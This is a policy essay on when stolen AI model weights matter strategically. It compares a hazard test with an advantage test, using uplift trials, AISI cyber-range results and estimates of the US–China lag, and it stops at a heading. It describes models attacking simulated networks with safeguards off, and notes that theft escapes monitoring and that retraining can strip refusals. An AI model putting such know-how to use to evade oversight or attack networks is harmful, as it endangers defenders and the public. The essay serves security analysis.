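# When does a stolen AI model matter strategically? Absolute hazard and relative advantage as tests

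## What are the two tests?

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer produces through expensive training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having trained it. Governments and AI companies have to decide which models' weights need protection against theft by a state, how much protection they need, and why.

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna represents Silicon Valley in the US House of Representatives and is the senior Democrat on its select committee on China. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French text of Alexandra Alper's Reuters story, reports that he asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for an account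 of their defences. In one sentence of the letters, Khanna wrote that theft of an advanced model's weights by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI at a click.

The danger to humanity depends on what the model can do, and it would exist even if several other countries had better models. The theft's effect on the US lead depends on what China already has. If Chinese developers could match the model themselves, stealing it would reduce that lead very little, however dangerous the model was.

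People who worry about stolen weights often give both reasons without separating them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists both the loss of years of technological advantage and the abuse of unprotected models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter article from July 2026, argues both that China must not have better models than the United States and that Chinese releases may spread dangerous capabilities to non-state actors. In April 2026 Senator Banks's office (2026) published letters asking nine AI companies whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models. The letters call the technology critical to "national security and economic leadership", which could cover either reason.

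### What a thief gets

These numbers are called parameters. *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. That is small relative to what a leading model is worth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

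*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, equates access to the weights with having trained the model oneself. Researchers at RAND make a more careful claim, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in "some (though not all) cases".

RAND's caution seems right, because weights do nothing until somebody runs them. A model of K3's size, at one byte per parameter, would fill the memory of fourteen 200-gigabyte chips. A state could obtain that many, but it would need many more to run the model for an army or for a whole country's research laboratories. Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000, according to leaked remarks that Transformer reported.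 Stolen weights would spare a developer in his position the training run, but he would still need chips to run the model and engineers who could build the other software that a commercial AI product requires.

A thief escapes the developer's supervision. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter them, watch for misuse and cut off accounts. The developer can do none of this with a stolen copy, and cannot recall it. The copy does keep the model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests, because that habit is stored in the weights, but further training on harmful examples can remove it, as Bengio and colleagues note. They add that a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push companies towards caution.

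Theft in this sense differs from distillation, although politicians and companies often use the word "theft" for both. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which requires only ordinary access to the teacher. Google describes this as intellectual property theft through legitimate access routes rather than network intrusion, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic also grants that distillation is common and legitimate when a company applies it to its own models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank,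 a White House office found in April 2026 that such campaigns had reached an industrial scale. But a thief gets the model itself, while a distiller has to pay for a training run and gets an imitation that is good at some of what the teacher does.

Developers also put weights in other people's hands by choice when they release open-weight models, which anyone may download. Bengio and colleagues judge that stolen weights would pose similar risks to open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer who plans to publish can strip dangerous material from the training data, or test beforehand what the model does after being deliberately retrained for harm, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025. A developer who expected to keep the weights private may have skipped such steps. It matters more for the American lead that a thief may be the only other party to have the model,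 whereas publication gives it to everyone at once.

### The public record

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights, according to Bengio and colleagues, though intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. Later evidence is thin and not fully consistent. In February 2026 Google said it had not seen advanced hacking groups attack frontier models directly, SecurityBrief UK reported. Alper, writing at the end of September, says few cases of stolen weights are known, rather than none, but names no case. Copying also leaves the original file in place, so a victim might not notice the theft, and might not announce it after noticing. The April letters from the Senate asked companies whether they had any policy of telling the government about security threats.

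Nobody seems to take the short record as proof of good defences. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April that the United States could not protect its weights if the party decided to steal them, according to the committee's Democrats. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

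RAND grades defences on five security levels, according to the attackers they could hold off. SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states, even in their highest-priority operations. The scale doesn't specify which level each model needs, and deciding that requires a test of what makes a theft matter.

### Two definitions

Under the absolute hazard test, a stolen model matters if its capabilities could cause severe harm in the thief's hands, whatever models the thief's rivals have.

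Under the relative advantage test, a stolen model matters if it gives a rival state capabilities it could not otherwise have had at that time.

The hazard is "absolute" in that it doesn't depend on the race between countries. If the thief's competitors acquire a better model the day after the theft, the stolen one can still do everything it could before. The harm does depend on the thief, since patient help with growing a pathogen may matter a great deal to a small group but hardly at all to a state with its own weapons laboratories.

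The advantage test is narrower than the hazard test because only a rival state can satisfy it. A criminal gang that steals the world's most capable model does not count unless it passes the weights to a government. The advantage test is also wider, because the capability need not be dangerous in itself. A model that designs better chips or speeds up AI research could pass without helping anyone hurt people.

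In the definition, "could not otherwise have had" covers every other way the rival could get the same capability, whether through its own developers, a public download, rented access or distillation. "At that time" means that getting the capability sooner counts. A rival that would have built an equivalent model eight months later gains eight months from the theft, but the definition doesn't determine whether those months are worth anything.

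### Four baselines

Both tests involve a comparison. This is obvious for the advantage test, but it is also true of the hazard test, because saying that a model helps to build a weapon means that it helps more than something else does. Uplift is how much a model raises a given actor's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. Writers on the subject use four baselines, and much of the confusion over "relative" risk comes from switching between them.

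Suppose a stolen model scores 80 on a measure of skill at attacking computer networks. The scores in this example are invented, and real measures are less simple.

| Baseline | Its score | What the stolen model adds | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 20 | 60 | How much does the model help someone who would otherwise have only search engines and textbooks? |
| The best public model | 70 | 10 | How much does the theft add to what anyone can download? |
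| The rival's own best model | 75 | 5 | How much does the rival gain? |
| The victim's best model | 90 | −10 | How far behind does the rival remain? |

The most natural comparison for the hazard test is with no AI. Researchers make this comparison in uplift studies by giving one group a model and another, for example, only internet access, then measuring how each group does on the same task.

The comparison with public models is called marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Marginal risk still concerns harm by anyone, measured from a higher baseline, so it differs from the advantage test, though the two are easy to confuse. Bengio and colleagues, discussing open releases, warn that small increases can add up. A series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, may end in a large increase that no single comparison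 would have caught.

The baseline for the advantage test is the score of the rival's own best model or the best public model, whichever is higher, because a state can also download public models. In the table, the baseline is 75. If the best public model had scored 78, the theft would have added 2 points instead of 5.

Comparing the stolen model with the victim's best shows how much of the lead remains. The victim was 15 points ahead before the theft (90 against 75) and is 10 ahead after it. Khanna's click therefore erases the lead only if the thief takes a model close to the victim's best. Stealing last year's model might be a real gain for the rival but still leave it behind.

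All of these baselines except the first change over time. In written testimony of April 2026, Mahmood put China's lag behind the United States at about seven months. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at six to twelve months in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that K3 rivalled leading American models on some important benchmarks. Because K3 is open-weight, it raised the public baseline as well as China's. The baselines may also be less independent than they look in the table. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, China's own best model already has some of the capabilities a thief would want, and a theft would add less than a comparison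 with unaided Chinese work would suggest.

The term "frontier model" also implies a baseline. RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most capable models at the time of their development. Whether a rule protecting "frontier models" covers a given model therefore depends on how that model compares with others, even if the rule's drafters say their concern is danger.

### How to read a policy text

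Laws, export controls and company frameworks seldom name either test. One has to work out which they apply, and four questions help.

- What triggers protection? The trigger is the condition that brings a model under the rule. A list of dangerous abilities points to the hazard test, and a comparison with the best foreign model points to the advantage test. A figure for the computing power used in training could stand in for either. It is also worth checking whether the trigger stays where the drafters put it or moves as other models improve, in which case it is a floating threshold.
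- What reason does the text give? A preamble may talk about weapons while the trigger tracks the frontier. Where the two diverge, the trigger decides which models a company actually has to guard.
- What exempts a model? If protection lapses once similar weights are public, the drafters have adopted the public baseline. If it lapses once a rival country catches up, they are applying the advantage test, whatever they call it.
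- Against whom does the text protect the model? The hazard test has to reckon with any thief who could do severe harm, and the advantage test only with rival states. Defences at SL3 would be of some use against a terrorist group and probably of little use against a determined government.

In his letters, as Alper reports them, Khanna clearly answers two of these questions. He gives both reasons, and he has both China and non-state actors in mind. But the only condition he sets is that a model be "advanced", and Alper mentions no exemption, so a company following the letters would not know whether to keep guarding a model after Chinese developers had matched it.

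## How does the hazard test work?

Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights, made the case for the hazard test in an interview about the study. Asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models overtakes them, he said this was relevant if the worry was competition between countries, but he was most concerned that somebody would use a model to do something terrible. If an evaluation showed that a model made this possible, he didn't really care that its developer would have a more capable one a few months later.

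This is hard to dispute, but a developer who accepts it has to keep guarding each dangerous model after replacing it, so the number of models to guard grows with every generation.

RAND used a similar idea to set the scope of its study. Nevo and his co-authors left out models whose weights are not critical to secure. They named a risk to public safety as "one reason" for calling weights critical, which leaves room for others, such as the commercial and national-security motives they mention elsewhere. They called the assessment of large-scale risk "a nascent field" and suggested that developers could match security to each model's assessed risk, or secure potentially risky models by default if nobody has assessed them yet.

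The test is also practical because a developer can apply it to its own model with its own testers, without knowing what laboratories in another country have built.

### From a harm to a security level

Turning Nevo's worry into a rule takes five decisions.

1. Choose a harm and describe how someone would bring it about. "Cyberattack" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malware are separate tasks, and a model may be good at only one of them.
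2. Choose an actor, such as a novice, a skilled group or a state.
3. Measure the uplift the model gives that actor, compared with a stated baseline.
4. Set a threshold, which is the amount of uplift at which the model counts as dangerous. Some companies name theirs, as OpenAI does with "Critical".
5. Match the threshold to a security level, such as one of RAND's five.

The choice of actor can determine the result of the hazard test. The table below uses invented percentages to compare three actors attempting the same attack with and without the same model.

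| Actor | Chance of success without the model | Chance with it | Rise in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 | 20 |
| Skilled group | 10% | 30% | 20 | 3 |
| State with its own weapons programme | 95% | 96% | 1 | about 1 |

The model multiplies the novice's chances by 20, but the skilled group gains far more in percentage points. Which should worry a developer more depends on how many of each would try. The state gains almost nothing on either measure, because it could already carry out the attack. A developer that set its threshold based on novices would call this model dangerous, even though stealing it would hardly make a state more dangerous.

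So theft by a state needs some further reason to matter under the hazard test. One possibility is that the model helps experts with problems they haven't solved. The evidence from hacking is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluation of OpenAI's model on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite". A leading state presumably employs people who can do work of that grade. On these results, the model would let the state do much more hacking, but perhaps wouldn't give its experts a skill they lacked.

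A model might also help a state design a kind of weapon that no weapons programme has yet. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that generative AI helped scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute compose a complete, working genome, and that 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. These viruses attack bacteria rather than people, and the scientists used specialised genome models, which can be fairly small. The work is therefore better evidence that AI can design new viruses than that a stolen general-purpose model could. A rule that protects only the largest general models might miss the specialised models that matter most for this hazard.

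The remaining possibility is that the state loses the weights or passes them to an armed group it supports, in which case the novice's row of the table applies again. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clearer case is a Meta language model in 2023. But a government that understood what it had stolen would have reason to keep the weights away from terrorists, who might use them against it.

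The choice of security level depends partly on whom the model would help. If it would greatly help novices but give states nothing new, the developer mainly needs to keep out criminals and terrorists, and SL3 might be enough unless the developer expects a state to leak the weights. If the model would give a state's own experts something new, only SL5 is meant to keep that state out. Developers can't be sure which case applies. Nevo, who now directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, told Hindustan Times that nobody knows which actor will try to exploit AI's abilities in biology first.

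### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct public measurement of uplift. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, so they resembled a stolen copy more than a commercial product.

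The participants attempted five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a laboratory stand-in for a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

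AI showed some signs of helping below that level. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

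So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial also left out parts of a real project, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory.

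Even with a precise estimate, a developer wouldn't know where to put the threshold, because a laboratory trial can't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die. Suppose that a hundred people a year attempt an attack that would kill a million, and that each has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. If a model multiplied each person's chance by 1.42, the toll would rise by 4,200. At the ends of the interval, it would fall by 2,600 or rise by 16,200. I invented all the inputs except the ratios, and a ratio for one laboratory task may not apply to a whole attack. But uplift that Hong and colleagues reasonably call modest could still be intolerable if the harm were large enough. They note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful.

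The models have also changed since the trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where the AI group had failed. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set before assembling them. In the original records, 56 people requested the right fragments but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that poor manual skill was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments and then used them. By their last attempt, only 29 were using both the right fragments and the right method. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

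Bad advice from the models may therefore explain many of the failures. The 41% is probably an overestimate, since the people who chose correctly may already have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues grant that the others might have failed in the lab anyway. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect later trials to find more uplift, though they did not run a new trial.

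Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience was never much of a safeguard, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells, well above expectations, but about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence.

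Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer adds safeguards unless tests can rule out the hazard. The main result of Hong and colleagues' trial was not statistically significant, so it would have given a developer who required significance no reason to safeguard any of the models in the trial.

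The trial is less relevant to theft by a state, which would give the model to trained biologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that they can recognise a wrong answer and work out what to ask next, while novices often can't. An expert might therefore get more out of the same model than a novice, despite having less to learn from it.

### Simulated attacks on networks

In hacking, the best public evidence is about what models can do by themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

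In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of one cyber range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. It could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. The networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

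AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With ten attempts each, luck could account for some of the improvement. Still, developers keep training models that already have a name and a test report, so a thief might take a later version than the one tested.

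On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder range, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Starting without login credentials, the models had to take control of the part of the network that held a fictional company's research. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

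This is limited evidence that AI can break into any company. A mistake in the router settings gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main defences for technical reasons. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar warnings but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

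AISI cautions that it tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't describe what a paying customer could do. They come closer to what a thief could do, because stealing the weights gets an attacker past safeguards and monitoring, which AISI lists among the barriers between a test result and a real attack. The thief would still have to get into the target's network and avoid its security team.

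None of these tests measures uplift. Help Net Security points out that AISI did not look at how much the models could help a human attacker. That omission may not matter much for a novice, because a model that finishes the job alone replaces the skill the novice lacks. A state already has skilled hackers, so a stolen model would mostly let it run more attacks at lower cost. At $168 a run, a thousand runs would cost roughly $168,000, although a thief would pay for its own chips rather than OpenAI's prices. Whether a thousand such attacks would do severe harm depends largely on the defenders.

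The results also make it harder to set a threshold. AISI said in May that its evidence could not show when AI would reach a given level of capability. Then Zero Energy went from no successes with one model to only successes with that model's successor. A developer that had planned to strengthen its security after the first few successes would have had no warning. This seems to illustrate RAND's 2024 argument that adequate security requires investment well before the capabilities it is meant to protect arrive.

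### What can anyone download already?

One objection to measuring a model's hazard is that securing a private model prevents nothing if a terrorist can download a public one that is just as helpful. This objection comes from the debate over open-weight models, in which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a framework for assessing marginal risk.

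The framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In one of their examples, a language model may give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but such information is also available on the internet.

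Kapoor and colleagues' method doesn't depend on their own verdicts from 2024, some of which have held up better than others. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, partly because they knew of no successful malicious use and partly because attackers had long had other tools for it. AISI's results make that judgment a poor guide to the models of late 2026, though Kapoor and colleagues did say that the risk would change as capabilities improved.

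The objection is clearly right about theft in the extreme case, where the stolen model is already public. RAND accepts that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The case is harder when the stolen model is somewhat better than the best public one. In the invented scores used earlier, the best public model scored 70 and the stolen model 80. Suppose that severe harm becomes likely at 60. Both models are past that threshold, so the stolen model is dangerous even though it scores only 10 points higher than a model anyone can download.

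I think this reply is correct, but it shows only that the stolen model is dangerous. Guarding the model might not have made the world much safer, because the public model would still be there. It would have prevented only whatever extra harm comes from the difference between 70 and 80.

A stolen model that scores only moderately higher than a public one could still add a lot of harm, because harm need not rise smoothly with a score. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. If the public model were at Sol's level and the stolen one at Astra's, an average over many tasks might show a moderate gap and hide the much larger gap on the task that mattered.

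A workable hazard test therefore compares a model with having no AI, to see whether it is dangerous, and with the best public model, to see whether guarding it would do any good. The test is still "absolute" because neither comparison involves rival states' private models. It also reconciles Nevo's argument with RAND's remark about public copies. The superseded model in Nevo's argument is worth guarding as long as its successors stay private, but guarding it would be pointless if an equally dangerous model were public.

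Unlike Nevo's argument on its own, the second comparison implies a limit on how long protecting a model is useful. In tests during 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. It later found smaller gaps, measured against frontier models up to February 2026, but cautioned that open models might not repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they did keep up, guarding a dangerous model would delay others' access to similar capabilities by months rather than years.

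A developer who wants to stop guarding a model on these grounds should have to show that a public model is just as capable of causing the particular harm. Equal scores on general benchmarks aren't enough, since the public model's developer may have removed dangerous material from its training data. Testing only for known dangers wouldn't be enough either. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't account for risks nobody has thought of, and a thief with a permanent copy would have years to look for them.

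## How does the advantage test work?

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, made an early and forceful argument for guarding a lead in AI. He expected models to become able to do the work of AI researchers within a few years and then to improve very fast, so that a country even a year or two ahead might gain a decisive military advantage. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, just before this fast improvement began. A thief that had been far behind could then start the same process and erase the leader's margin. Aschenbrenner also valued a long lead because a country two years ahead can slow down to deal with a safety problem, which a lead of two months probably wouldn't allow.

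A government can accept the advantage test without accepting this timetable. A general-purpose model helps with almost everything a state does. It can help engineers design chips and aircraft faster, companies write software more cheaply, and intelligence agencies read more of what they intercept. None of these uses is catastrophic, so a developer looking for dangerous capabilities might overlook them all. But military and economic power are partly relative. A country becomes less safe if a rival starts improving its missiles faster than the country can improve its aircraft, even if neither side attacks.

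Later writers have made related arguments. In a 2025 paper on the national security problems that very capable AI would raise, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed broad shifts in the balance of power separately from sudden new weapons and from non-experts building weapons of mass destruction. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. They add that countries without it will mostly be exposed in the future, since most successful intrusions still result from basic security failings. When more than 20 leaders and experts ranked priorities for *AI Security Priorities*, they gave the highest importance to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, though it is unclear from the ranking whether they had danger or advantage in mind.

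Even a short lead can protect people. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with the best closed models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can exploit those weaknesses with similar models that lack safeguards. A theft would cut that time short, perhaps without the defenders knowing. This argument also depends on the hazard test, because defenders need the time only if the model is dangerous.

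The advantage test is weak because it counts harm to only one side. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on the methods behind AI models, calls it "a complex and highly contested question" whether the spread of broad improvements in AI is good or bad for society. A neutral country, for example, might welcome a second supplier. The test makes most sense for a government that has already decided that it or an ally should stay ahead.

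### A copy can only draw level

A perfect copy of a model is only as good as the original, so a thief can at most match the victim's best model by copying it. Any superiority has to come from something else.

An advantage might come from chips, because a state with more of them can run more copies of a model or let each copy work longer on a problem. It might also come from faster adoption. If the thief's ministries and factories put a model to work within weeks while the victim's take a year, the thief will get more out of an equally capable model.

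A thief may also face fewer restrictions. In June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. A government that had already stolen them could have kept using them after American businesses lost access.

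### A worked example

How much a rival gains from stealing a model depends on how far behind the rival is, how fast the frontier moves, how many chips the rival has to run the model, and whether the model speeds up the rival's own research. The lag and the pace of the frontier are the easiest to quantify.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored about 159, a rise of roughly 13 points a year. For rounder numbers, suppose the frontier rises 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, and the rival follows the same path four months behind.

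If the rival steals the best released model, its best score immediately rises by 4 × 1.25 = 5 points. Its own developers would have reached that score in four months, so the gain shrinks to zero over that time. If the rival instead steals an unreleased model that is three months further ahead, its score rises by 7 × 1.25 = 8.75 points, and its developers need seven months to match the stolen model.

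More generally, let *r* be the monthly rise of the frontier, *L* the rival's lag in months, and *H* the number of months by which the stolen model is ahead of the best released one. The theft initially adds *r*(*L* + *H*) points, and this gain shrinks to zero over *L* + *H* months. The total gain over that time is *r*(*L* + *H*)²/2. The gap is squared because a larger gap makes the gain both bigger and longer-lasting. The released model gives the rival 10 "point-months" and the unreleased one 30.6, so a three-month head start triples the total. Under this test, the models that most need protection may be unreleased ones.

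Both gains expire because the rival's own research continues at its old pace. Suppose instead that the stolen released model doubles the speed of that research until the rival's own models match the stolen one. The rival then catches up with the stolen model in two months instead of four. Even if its research then returns to the old pace, the rival stays two months ahead of where it would have been, so its lag falls from four months to two.

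| Theft | Points gained at once | After 2 months | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months | Total over the year (point-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Unreleased model, three months further ahead | 8.75 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 0 | 0 | 30.6 |
| Released model that also speeds up research | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 32.5 |

The doubling is an invented figure. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models are already speeding up their research, but it doesn't give a rate.

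However much the stolen model helps, the rival can't save more than the four months it would have needed to build an equal one, because after that it would have had the same help from its own model. But if models start to improve themselves as quickly as Aschenbrenner expected, capability could rise greatly in four months, and the same saving in time would be a much larger gain in points.

### How large is the lag?

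Epoch AI, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, have published estimates of the lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) doesn't give its result in months, so its lag in the table below is calculated from the models' release dates. The most recent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings.

| Source and date | Models behind | What the tests covered | Lag |
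|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | Many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
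| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

The two estimates from May differ by a factor of two. Under the formula above, a stolen model is four times as valuable when the lag is eight months as when it is four. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in method.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule is generous because an open model can count as caught up while still scoring lower. If Epoch had required a higher score, the average lag would have been six months. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

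The worked example probably understates what a thief would gain, because it uses a gap of 5 points rather than 8. With a gap of 8 and progress of 15 points a year, the released model would add 8 points and take 6.4 months to match. The unreleased model would add 11.75 points and take 9.4 months.

CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing that assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the best Chinese and American models over time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

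DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI included private tests, which developers are less likely to have trained on, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that its own estimate may therefore be too low.

The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and disputes its claim that the gap is widening. A private index by the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That would rule out picking favourable tests afterwards, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the measured gap.

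AISI tested GLM-5.2 on two kinds of hacking task. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. On the simulated network The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the result from the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about anything besides hacking.

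That warning seems sensible, because the lag varies widely between subjects. In CAISI's May tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hard hacking puzzles and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 100% and 97%. A state that wanted help with mathematics problems like these would have gained almost nothing by stealing GPT-5.5.

The advantage also depends on which model is stolen. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, according to CAISI. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. On this measure, a thief who already had GLM-5.2 would have gained almost twice as much from Mythos Preview as from GPT-5.5.

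An average score can also hide differences in the kinds of attack that models can carry out. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the same benchmark, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that it did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models did so on about 20. CAISI gives K3's overall hacking score a wide margin of error because it is based on this one benchmark.

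### From open models to countries

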